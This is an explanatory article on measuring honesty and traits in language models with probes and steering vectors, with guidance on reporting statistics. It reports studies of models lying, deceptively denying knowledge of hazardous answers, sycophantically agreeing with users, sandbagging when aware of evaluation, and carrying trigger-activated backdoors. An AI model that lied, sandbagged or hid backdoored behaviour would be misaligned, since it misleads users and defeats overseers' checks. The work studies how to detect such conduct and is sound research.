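Honesty is harder to study with paired prompts than evaluation awareness is. A researcher can tell a model whether it is being tested, but cannot simply look up what information it has. A false statement may be a lie or a mistake, and the wording can be identical in both cases.

### Searching for knowledge without labels

An early method tried to get around this by using no correct answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", without labelling which one was true.

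Averaging the differences would not work here. If "yes" is right for half of the questions, truth cancels and the average mostly contains the difference between the words "yes" and "no". Burns and colleagues remove that average by centring the "yes" and "no" activations separately, then look for truth in what is left. They call the method contrast-consistent search. It trains a probe, a simple classifier that turns an activation into a number between 0 and 1, to minimise the average of this loss over all questions:

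loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

p⁺ is the probe's output for the "yes" text and p⁻ is its output for the "no" text. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

The probe's answer is "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above one half. The loss doesn't show which of the two groups of answers means "yes", so the researchers scored each result both ways and kept the higher accuracy.

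Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were 67.2% accurate, and a classifier trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried starting the prompt with questions that had been answered wrongly. This reduced one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model stayed above 80%. The probe seemed to detect information in the model about the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong.

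### Why the loss can't pick out knowledge

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies both conditions. The argument for the method had been that few features other than truth would satisfy them.

Take any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question mentions an animal. Define a probe by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is

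[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

The second term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is always 0. A sum of squares can't be negative, so this probe has the lowest possible loss. Its final answer is the average of h and h, which is h. That answer indicates whether the question mentions an animal, and a probe that indicated the truth could not have a lower loss.

Ten questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and all of them have zero loss. An eleventh question doubles that number without ruling any out, so more data of the same kind can't fix this identification problem.

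The theorem covers all conceivable probes, but a real probe is usually linear and can't express every feature, and training may favour some features over others. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this and ran experiments to see which features the method finds in practice.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

In their first experiment, the researchers gave the model Chinchilla-70B two versions of each film review, one followed by the word "positive" and the other by "negative". They then added "Banana" to the end of both versions in half of the pairs, and "Shed" in the other half. They trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting values. Without the extra words, the probes usually recovered whether the review was positive. With them, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Principal component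 analysis and k-means clustering, a standard way of finding groups in data, also separated the pairs by the added word.

Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so under the linear assumption behind the mixture formula, the word's effect should cancel when one text's activation is subtracted from the other's. Principal component analysis of these differences still detected the word, so the model must combine the label and the word in some way other than adding a separate part for each.

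A second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The methods now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model was more resistant, but showed a similar pattern once the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

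The probe results fit two explanations. The probes may have found a representation of what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the probes may instead have found a simpler feature, which is whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the text.

### What labels add

If a researcher knows which text in each pair is true, they can always subtract the false text's activations from the true text's. Truth then has the same sign in every difference and survives the averaging, while "yes" and "no" cancel if each is the right answer half of the time. In the experiments with bananas and Alice, a classifier trained on the correct labels still worked well, so the activations did contain the review's sentiment. The methods without labels had picked a more prominent feature.

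Labels also let researchers rule out some rival explanations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how well the wording of a statement predicts whether it is true. A classifier that saw only the words was trained on statements about cities and scored 50% on negated statements about Spanish translations. Published probes trained and tested on the same two sets of statements had scored 96% and 99% in two Llama 2 models, so they can't have relied on the kind of wording the classifier used.

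The results also depend on which layer the activations come from. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. Between layers 4 and 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes classified almost all the original kind of statement correctly and almost all the negated kind incorrectly. They had learned something like whether the city and country belong together, which makes the original kind of statement true but the negated kind false. Probes on the middle layers did not have this problem.

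### Statements that separate truth from its rivals

Most datasets of true and false statements consist of plain facts and plain falsehoods, such as the first two rows below. On these, what is true is also what most people believe and what the speaker would approve of, so even with labels, a direction learned from them could represent any of the three.

| Statement | Speaker | True? | Widely believed? | Approved by the speaker? |
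|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Geography teacher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | Geography teacher | No | No | No |
| Bats can see | Someone who thinks bats are blind | Yes | No | No |
| Bats are blind | Zoologist | No | Yes | No |
| The Earth is flat | Flat-earther | No | No | Yes |

Only the last three rows distinguish between the explanations. A truth direction should give a high score to the third row, a direction for common belief to the fourth, and a direction for the speaker's approval to the fifth.

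Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, built a much larger set of this kind for 15 historical characters. One category contains falsehoods the character would have believed, such as the claim that an aether carries light waves, and another contains falsehoods the character would have rejected. They trained Llama-3.3-70B to speak as each character and scored the statements with a truth probe, on a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1. Falsehoods the character would have believed scored 0.43, while true statements the character would also have accepted scored 0.86.

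Training on the character accounted for only 0.05 of the 0.43. These falsehoods already scored well above ordinary ones before that training, perhaps because they are more plausible. This is evidence against the probe mainly measuring the speaker's approval, but it could well be measuring plausibility rather than truth. The direction that separates what the character would believe from what they would reject was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, which also suggests that approval and truth are distinct.

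### Obedience as a rival to truth

The rivals aren't limited to kinds of belief. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 answers from three models, some given as an ordinary assistant and some as characters such as a flat-earther. Most existing probes could tell the true answers from the false ones when each answer followed its own prompt. But the prompt alone gives the answer away in that case, so the researchers also placed both answers after the same character's prompt. They then built three tests in which truth runs against something else:

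- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer is the more probable one.
- **Character's belief.** The character privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but the prompt doesn't tell the model to say so.
- **Obedience.** The prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)" and the false one is "[11]".

The scores show how often a probe on Llama-3.3-70B ranks a true answer above a false one. Guessing would give 0.5, and 0 means the ranking is always wrong.

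| What the probe learned from | Same character's prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| True and false facts | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
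| True and false facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All four existing probes in the table failed the obedience test badly. In ordinary training data a truthful answer is also an obedient one, so nothing in the data separates the two. The last row shows the researchers' own probe. Its training data resembles that of the row above, but adds one more topic and a set of questions on which the model is told to give the wrong answer. On those questions a truthful answer is disobedient, so the data distinguishes truth from obedience.

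von Klinski and colleagues admit that the perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data with those rivals in mind. The improvement on the characters' answers is better evidence, since no characters appear in the training data. It still doesn't prove that the probe measures only truth. In Gemma 4, the probe trained on "Did you lie?" passed all three tests almost perfectly, yet scored 0.17 when both answers followed the same character's prompt. Some other rival, which nobody has identified, must explain that.

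### Sycophantic lies

Truth probes have particular trouble detecting when a model agrees with a user's mistake, the behaviour in the invented experiment. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. They then asked a model science and mathematics questions, and asked again after a supposed expert had given a different answer. When the model switched to the expert's answer, the probes barely detected it, scoring about 0.55. A probe trained on all the data, including these switches, did well on every kind.

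So there is a direction that works for all of these cases, but labelled facts alone aren't enough to find it. If the invented team used a probe trained on facts to test whether its steered model still "knows" that Sydney isn't the capital, the result would be very weak evidence.

A direction that detects truth may also be useless for steering. Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model and measured the log ratio of the probability of a correct answer to that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both changes are too small to make the model noticeably more or less truthful.

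### Lies that match honest answers word for word

Reading a reply is not always enough to tell whether it is a lie. For example, "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. In Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of this kind. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without looking inside the model, ranks lies above honest answers 92% of the time.

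The study compared two ways of building a direction. The first takes the average difference between the model's activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. The second contrasts 60 questions whose answers the model knows with 60 that nobody could answer. The same denial follows every question, so its wording cancels out when the two sets of activations are subtracted.

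They then tested both kinds of direction on 190 replies with identical text, 78 of them lies. Of 1,000 random directions, the top 2.5% scored at least 0.733 on this test. The main directions built from characters fell below that threshold, scoring between 0.71 and 0.72, while the knowledge direction scored 0.793. The knowledge direction also beat the random threshold clearly in Mistral (0.840 against 0.755) and narrowly in Qwen (0.602 against 0.584), but not in Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies.

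When the reply is held constant, the two groups still differ in their questions, so the direction may partly represent the kind of question. A program given only the questions could tell the groups apart 95% of the time. When Al Zami and colleagues wrote better-matched questions, the figure fell to 86% and the new direction was almost the same as the old one. This weakens the concern but doesn't remove it, because 86% is still far above chance.

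### What the model believed before it lied

Labelling a statement a lie also assumes something about what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They found little evidence of such contrary beliefs in seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive. They therefore trained 13 models to state the true belief in their written reasoning and then deny it in their answer. Three detectors that use activations or output probabilities had median accuracies of 81% to 85% on models that were merely told to lie. On the 13 trained models, the medians fell to between 50% (chance) and 65%.

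A simple way to establish what a model believes is to ask it first. *Telling FIBS* (2026) puts a multiple-choice question to a model ten times in a neutral setting and keeps the question only if all ten answers agree. It then adds a hint that pushes the model towards another answer, and samples until it has both an honest and a dishonest reply to the same question. This removes both differences between questions and doubts about what the model believes.

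The invented team could use the same idea to find out how many of its model's agreements are lies. Suppose the steered model agrees with false claims in 60% of responses, and the unsteered model answers 90% of the questions correctly in a neutral setting. Then at least 60 + 90 − 100 = 50% of all responses are agreements on questions that the model answered correctly. The most this figure can be is 60%, so between 83% and 100% of the agreements are lies. Matching the two answers to each question would give a single figure instead of a range. The team should also ask the steered model the neutral questions, in case the vector changed its beliefs as well as its responses.

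### Self-report and behaviour under the same steering

Naming a direction after a character trait can hide a difference between a model's self-reports and its behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built "risk-taking" vectors in nine ways and tested them in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two psychology games in which players turn over cards or pump up a balloon for a growing reward that they may lose. They measured self-report with a general personality questionnaire and one about risky activities. They applied each vector to the same layers at the same strength in the games and the questionnaires.

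The nine methods fall into four groups. The table shows the median change for each, divided by the typical change from random vectors. The researchers counted a change as real if it was above 3.5.

| Source of the vector | Games | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
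| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The descriptions and profiles changed self-report in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and game, but changed behaviour in none. Raising the strength up to eightfold did not change this pattern. A researcher who built a vector from descriptions of a daring person and checked it with a questionnaire would conclude that it makes the model take risks, although it does not do so in these games.

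The game instructions seem to be an exception, since they affect both. But they include phrases such as "as many cards as possible", so the vector may just push the model towards large numbers. The researchers built twelve directions for cues like this and removed them from the vectors. Only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained, with an interval from 18% to 47%, and it was no longer distinguishable from the effect of random vectors. If the removed directions did not also represent willingness to take risks, that willingness explains at most about a third of the original effect. This limit could be too low, because wanting more cards may be part of taking risks in this game.

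The vector from the model's own choices kept only 7% of its effect when the researchers applied it to the other game, so these results don't establish it as the true risk-taking direction. Its large effect in the first game is weaker evidence than it seems, because the vector came from choices in that game. Each kind of vector worked best on the outcome that most resembled its source.

The results are strong evidence against assuming that one direction represents one trait. The vectors that change behaviour are nearly at right angles to those that change self-report, and removing either group's directions from the other's vectors leaves at least 92% of the effect. When Kocielnik and colleagues combined one vector from each group with opposite signs, the model's reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases.

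The study covers one trait, fairly small models and single decisions, which is a fair reason not to generalise to every trait. A defender of traits could add that people's risk-taking also varies from one area of life to another. Even so, a trait that varies by situation needs several directions, not one. A study of "risk-taking" therefore has at least two target effects, one on self-report and one on behaviour, and should report them separately.

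### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to monitor and control character traits. Kocielnik and colleagues tested a version that starts from a short description, such as "risk-seeking and bold", and computes the vector by averaging activations over the model's own responses. It was among the methods that never changed behaviour in the games, although the model's own responses might be expected to capture behaviour better than a description that someone else wrote.

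This is one trait, and a character's manner of speaking can have little effect in a game that ends in a single choice of a number. Al Zami and colleagues used a similar method with deceptive and honest characters and found a clear effect in conversation. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a role with an embarrassing fact to hide. Steering towards the deceptive characters reduced the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20 over 27 scenarios, while steering in two random directions did not reduce it. The steered answers also took on the deceptive characters' style, so style may explain the effect. Gao and colleagues' sycophancy direction likewise changed open-ended answers as intended, but not multiple-choice ones.

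The data don't show whether a persona vector that works in conversation will also affect choices, purchases or tool calls, so a researcher who cares about those has to measure them.

### How the chat template changes self-description

Self-reports also depend on formatting that users never see. Developers wrap each message in a chat template, a fixed set of markers showing who is speaking. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight chat models about themselves with and without the template. A language model judged whether each response contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just an AI", or a claim to feel something:

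| Model and format | Disclaimer | Claim to feel something |
|---|---|---|
| Before chat training, no template | 12% | 5.5% |
| After chat training, no template | 36% | 15% |
| After chat training, with template | 53% | 1% |

Without the template, all eight models gave disclaimers less often and claimed to feel something more often, although their weights stayed the same. A study that gives a questionnaire in one format and a task in another therefore has an off-target difference between the two before it steers anything.

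The comparison lacks a fourth condition, in which the model has the template but no chat training. The template raises the disclaimer rate by 17 points after chat training, but we don't know how much it would change the rate before chat training. The disclaimer rate in the missing condition could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the effect of chat training when the template is present could be anywhere from −47 to +53 points.

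Maczan also built a disclaimer direction for three of the models from the average difference between activations with and without disclaimers. Adding it in chats with the template raised the disclaimer rate by 21 points on average, and subtracting it lowered the rate by about 16. Without the template, adding the direction restored disclaimers to at least the usual level. Maczan concludes that the direction is closely related to the mechanism the template uses.

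Matching one rate is weak evidence for that, partly because Maczan chose the strength to make the effect large. Removing the template lowers disclaimers and raises claims to feel something, whereas subtracting the direction lowered disclaimers but left those claims mostly unchanged. The random-direction control also failed in Qwen, where a random vector lowered disclaimers by 25 points and subtracting the disclaimer direction lowered them by only 10.

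### Which contrast to collect next

The most useful new data differ from one concept to the next:

| Concept | Point-identified | Bounded or open | Most useful further contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, without labels | How often the probe agrees with any feature that someone has labelled | Which feature the probe found | Questions on which the truth and a character's opinion differ, with labels for both |
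| Truth | A probe's accuracy on given statements, and the effect of steering with it | The effect of truth alone | True and false answers crossed with obedience, plausibility and the speaker's beliefs |
| Lying | A detector's accuracy on lies with a verified belief | Its accuracy on all lies | Honest and dishonest answers to the same question, after asking for the belief |
| Risk-taking | The effect of each vector on each game and questionnaire | The share due to willingness to take risks, at most about a third for game instructions if the removed cues carry none of it | Games in which the smaller number is the riskier choice |
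| Persona traits | The effect on the kind of text tested | The effect on choices and actions | The same vector in conversation and in tasks with consequences |
| Self-description | The effect of the template after chat training | The effect of chat training when the template is present | Models before chat training, with the template |

Most of these need only new prompts or a few more runs. Lying is the exception because, as Cooney and colleagues describe, testing a lie detector is circular. Researchers need lies told by a model whose real belief they know, and establishing that belief is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method already exposes. Nobody knows what share of all lies these are, but if it were half, a detector that caught 80% of them would catch between 40% and 90% of lies overall.

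## Reporting a result and judging someone else's

The ranges in earlier sections mostly assume unlimited data. A real study has a limited number of responses, so the ends of its range are only estimates. Suppose the invented team has 400 independent responses with the vector and 400 without. The standard error of the measured effect, meaning the typical size of its sampling error, is

√(0.3 × 0.7/400 + 0.6 × 0.4/400) = 0.034

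An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which puts the measured effect between 0.23 and 0.37.

### Sampling error around a range

With a cap of 50 points on the effect of warmth, the effect of deference was in [0.10, 0.50]. The ends of this range are the measured effect plus and minus 0.20, so each has the same standard error as the measured effect, 0.034. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, pointed out that researchers can choose whether a 95% interval should contain the whole range or only the true effect. An interval that contains the whole range in 95% of repeated studies has to extend 1.96 standard errors beyond each end, which gives [0.034, 0.566]. If it only has to contain the true effect, 1.645 standard errors are enough, and the interval is [0.045, 0.555].

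The multiplier is smaller because, when the range is wide, the interval can realistically miss the true effect on only one side. Suppose the true effect is 0.10, at the bottom of the range. The interval misses it if the estimate of the lower end is too high. It could also miss if the estimate of the upper end were too low by 0.40, but that is 12 standard errors and practically never happens. The team can therefore allow the full 5% for errors at the lower end. An estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors too high in 5% of studies, so the multiplier is 1.645. When the answer is a single value, the interval can miss on either side, so each side gets 2.5% and the multiplier is 1.96.

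For widths in between, the multiplier C solves

Φ(C + width/standard error) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below x. C is 1.96 at zero width, 1.68 when the range is one standard error wide, and 1.645 when it is much wider. If researchers used 1.645 for every range, an interval could get shorter when they became slightly unsure about warmth.

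Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that the general version of this method needs very accurate estimates of the width when it is close to zero. The invented team avoids this problem because its cap fixes the width at 0.40. A team that took the two ends from separate experiments could use Stoye's alternative, which gives an empty interval when the estimated lower end is far above the upper one. An empty interval suggests that one of the assumptions is false.

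The interval is calculated as if the cap on warmth's effect and the 0.4 units of warmth in the vector were both known. Collecting a hundred times as many responses would narrow it only to about [0.09, 0.51]. With 400 responses per condition, the interval stays above zero if a unit of warmth raises agreement by less than 61 points. With unlimited data, that limit would be 75 points.

### Choosing the best setting on the test questions

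The standard error is also valid only if the team chose its layer and strength without looking at the test results. Suppose the team tries 110 settings, as Hundia and colleagues did, and the vector has no effect at any of them, so the true agreement rate is always 30%. The highest measured rate will still average about 36% with 400 responses per setting, and about 46% with 50. If the team reports only the best setting, it will report an average rise of about 6 or 16 points from a vector that has no effect.

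The practice dates from early work on the method. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Panickssery and colleagues swept every layer and took the one with the largest effect. A study can avoid the resulting error by choosing the setting on some questions and measuring the effect on others. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) did this over five random splits of its questions, and vectors taken from a single last token still steered 20 to 41 percentage points better than vectors averaged over the answer. Raj's average gain also held up on new questions, so the error from choosing and measuring on the same questions can be small. It is most serious when a study has many settings, few questions and a weak effect.

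Testing many behaviours or strengths creates the same problem. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), researchers steered a model's stories along a direction labelled "social". At one low strength, the 95% intervals for steering towards and away from it both excluded zero. After correcting for the number of comparisons, both p-values were 0.055, so they did not count the effect as established. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies such corrections to every comparison a researcher ran, including those left out of the write-up.

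### Counting related prompts as independent

Questions that share a passage or topic tend to get similar results, so each adds less information than an unrelated question would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much this affects the standard error on two reading tests and a mathematics test. One of the reading tests has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and allowing for the shared passages tripled its standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. The mathematics test has 250 questions, each in ten languages, and its standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

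Suppose the invented team's 400 responses per condition came from 40 false claims, each worded in ten ways. If the team's standard error grew by the same factor as in the mathematics test, it would be 0.063, and the interval for deference would be [−0.004, 0.604]. That interval includes zero, so the team could no longer say that deference raises agreement. The real factor might be smaller, because some claims are easier to accept with or without steering, and running both conditions on the same claims and analysing the differences cancels this variation.

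Researchers can get the right standard error by resampling whole questions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. The team would draw at random from its 40 claims 40 times, allowing repeats, keep all ten wordings of each claim drawn, and recalculate the effect. The spread of the results over many such samples is the standard error.

Asking the same questions more often reduces the variance only to a limit. In one of Miller's examples, a second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, which matters if the team wants to describe false claims in general, but not if the target effect is about those 40 claims alone.

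Scoring the responses adds an error that collecting more of them can't reduce. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied evaluations in which a language model acts as the judge. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they ignored the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. As the sample grows, the usual confidence interval narrows but any error from the judge remains, so the interval contains the true value less often.

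### What random directions rule out

A random-direction control tests whether any disturbance of the same size would have changed the behaviour. The number of random vectors limits how strong this evidence can be. If the real vector were no different from n random ones, it would still have the largest effect with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 50% with one random vector, 9% with ten and 4% with 24. A study needs at least 19 random vectors to meet the usual 5% standard.

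Using a single random vector as the control can also distort the measured size of an effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the one random vector lowered the "social" measure by 6.6 points at a strength of 16. Steering towards "social" raised the measure to 23.7 points above that control, but only about 17 points above the unsteered model.

Almost any added vector can change the behaviour of some models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* compared its vectors with ten random ones. In Gemma 2 27B, random vectors hardly changed sycophancy, and the effects of the vectors for sceptical roles were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. In Qwen 3 32B, random vectors also reduced sycophancy and their effects varied widely, so the effects of the same role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the average. Part of the effect in Qwen may therefore be unrelated to scepticism.

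Raj also used two stricter controls. One kept the training examples but shuffled the labels marking which text in a pair showed the behaviour. The other scaled each control vector until it disrupted unrelated prompts as much as the real one did. Both also had an average gain near zero, far below that of the real vectors. Raj adds that these results don't make the direction a unique representation of the behaviour.

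That caution is justified because random vectors are easy to outperform. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector has a typical cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given direction, so it barely points towards warmth, deference or any other particular concept. A vector for a related concept is a harder test. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models towards a task and compared the task's vector with other vectors of the same length. In Llama, the task's vector scored 0.82 and none of the others scored above 0.09. In Qwen, it scored 0.54, well above a random vector's 0.18, but three non-random vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.67. With only the random control, the Qwen result would have looked specific to the task.

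### Two studies with negative results

In June 2026, a researcher tested whether evaluation awareness causes sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, in Llama-3.1-8B prompted to sandbag. The steering direction came from a crossed design that separated test framing from question format. Before looking at the results, the researcher set the conditions for calling the direction a cause. Steering from one extreme to the other had to move accuracy at least 5 points the expected way, accuracy had to change fairly steadily with steering strength, and the direction had to have a larger effect than 24 random directions.

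The researcher also fixed a rule for choosing the layer. At layer 24, the direction separated test prompts from deployment prompts almost perfectly, but with new wording it did little better than the controls. The rule selected layer 12, where the direction still worked well on new wording. Steering there changed accuracy by only 1.8 points, with a p-value of 0.20 against the random directions, which means that four or five of the 24 did at least as well. Steering at layer 24 changed accuracy by 11.3 points, which someone without the controls could have reported as a discovery, but accuracy moved the wrong way and by no more than random vectors could explain.

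The result doesn't show that awareness has no effect on sandbagging. The steering was so weak that it hardly changed the model's output on harmless prompts, and the researcher plans to try higher strengths. With 300 questions, the margin of error on a change in accuracy could be as large as 8 points, although comparing answers to the same questions would reduce it. To claim that an effect is negligible, a study should decide in advance how large a negligible effect can be and show that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. It also needs a check that it could have detected an effect. In this study, an early check gave 0% accuracy even for honest answers, which revealed that the scoring program was comparing letters with numbers.

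The second study concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in a probe for detecting such models. Steering with it worked no better than with random directions, and they found no single setting that disabled the backdoor in every model of a family and left the models usable. A direction based on the trigger itself worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

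### A model report

A good report of the invented experiment fits in one paragraph. This one adds a few invented details about the procedure:

> The target effect is the change in how often the model agrees with a user's false claim when deference rises and warmth stays the same. The team chose the layer and strength on 100 questions, then collected 400 responses with the vector and 400 without, each to a different geography question not used in that choice. Adding the vector raised agreement from 30% to 60%, an increase of 30 points (95% interval 23 to 37). None of 40 random vectors of the same length raised it by more than 4 points. The deferential prompts were also warmer, by 0.4 units per unit of deference. Without assumptions about warmth, the effect of deference alone is between −30 and 70 points (−34 to 74 with sampling error). If the effects of deference and warmth add, and a unit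 of warmth changes agreement by at most 50 points, the effect of deference is between 10 and 50 points (4.5 to 55.5). If warmth also never lowers agreement, it is between 10 and 30 (4.5 to 35.5). An interaction between deference and warmth of up to 10 points would extend each of the last two ranges by 10 points at both ends, so deference might have no effect. The team did not test other subjects, other strengths, longer conversations or agents.

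### Questions to ask about a published claim

| Question | Sign that something is wrong |
|---|---|
| Which effect is the claim about? | The experiment changed an output, but the paper says that a direction "encodes" a concept, a mismatch that Joshi and colleagues found in about half of the claims they surveyed |
| What else differs between the prompts in a pair? | The paper prints no pairs, or the pairs also differ in tone, length or format |
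| Which questions did the researchers use to choose the layer and strength? | The same ones that produced the main result |
| How many unrelated questions are there? | Thousands of responses to a few dozen questions, with error bars that count every response |
| What did other vectors of the same length do? | One random vector or none, and no vector for a related concept |
| Does the effect hold in another answer format? | Multiple-choice results only |
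| Is the steered text still coherent? | Benchmark scores, but no samples of text |
| Could the study have detected an effect? | "No effect", with a wide interval or very weak steering |
| What links the measured effect to the named concept? | A single number, with no range and no stated assumption |
| What did nobody test? | A conclusion about real use that comes from one kind of prompt |

*Playing Devil's Advocate* shows how to apply these questions. Its main claim is that vectors for sceptical roles reduce sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in Gemma, and 98% as much in Qwen. This claim concerns measured effects, so it doesn't depend on what the vectors represent. In each random split, the researchers tuned the vectors' strength and tested them on separate questions, keeping both orderings of a question on the same side. But they combined results from several splits, so 12%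 to 15% of the test questions were also used for tuning. They disclose this overlap but haven't measured its effect.

The random vectors are a bigger problem for the 98% in Qwen than for the 68% in Gemma. If steering with almost any vector reduces sycophancy in Qwen, two unrelated vectors could have similar effects, so the Gemma result is better evidence that the roles themselves matter. The paper also reports that Qwen answered all 16 factual questions correctly when steered towards a sceptic or a judge. This is encouraging, but a model that gets 17% of such questions wrong would have a 5% chance of answering 16 in a row correctly.
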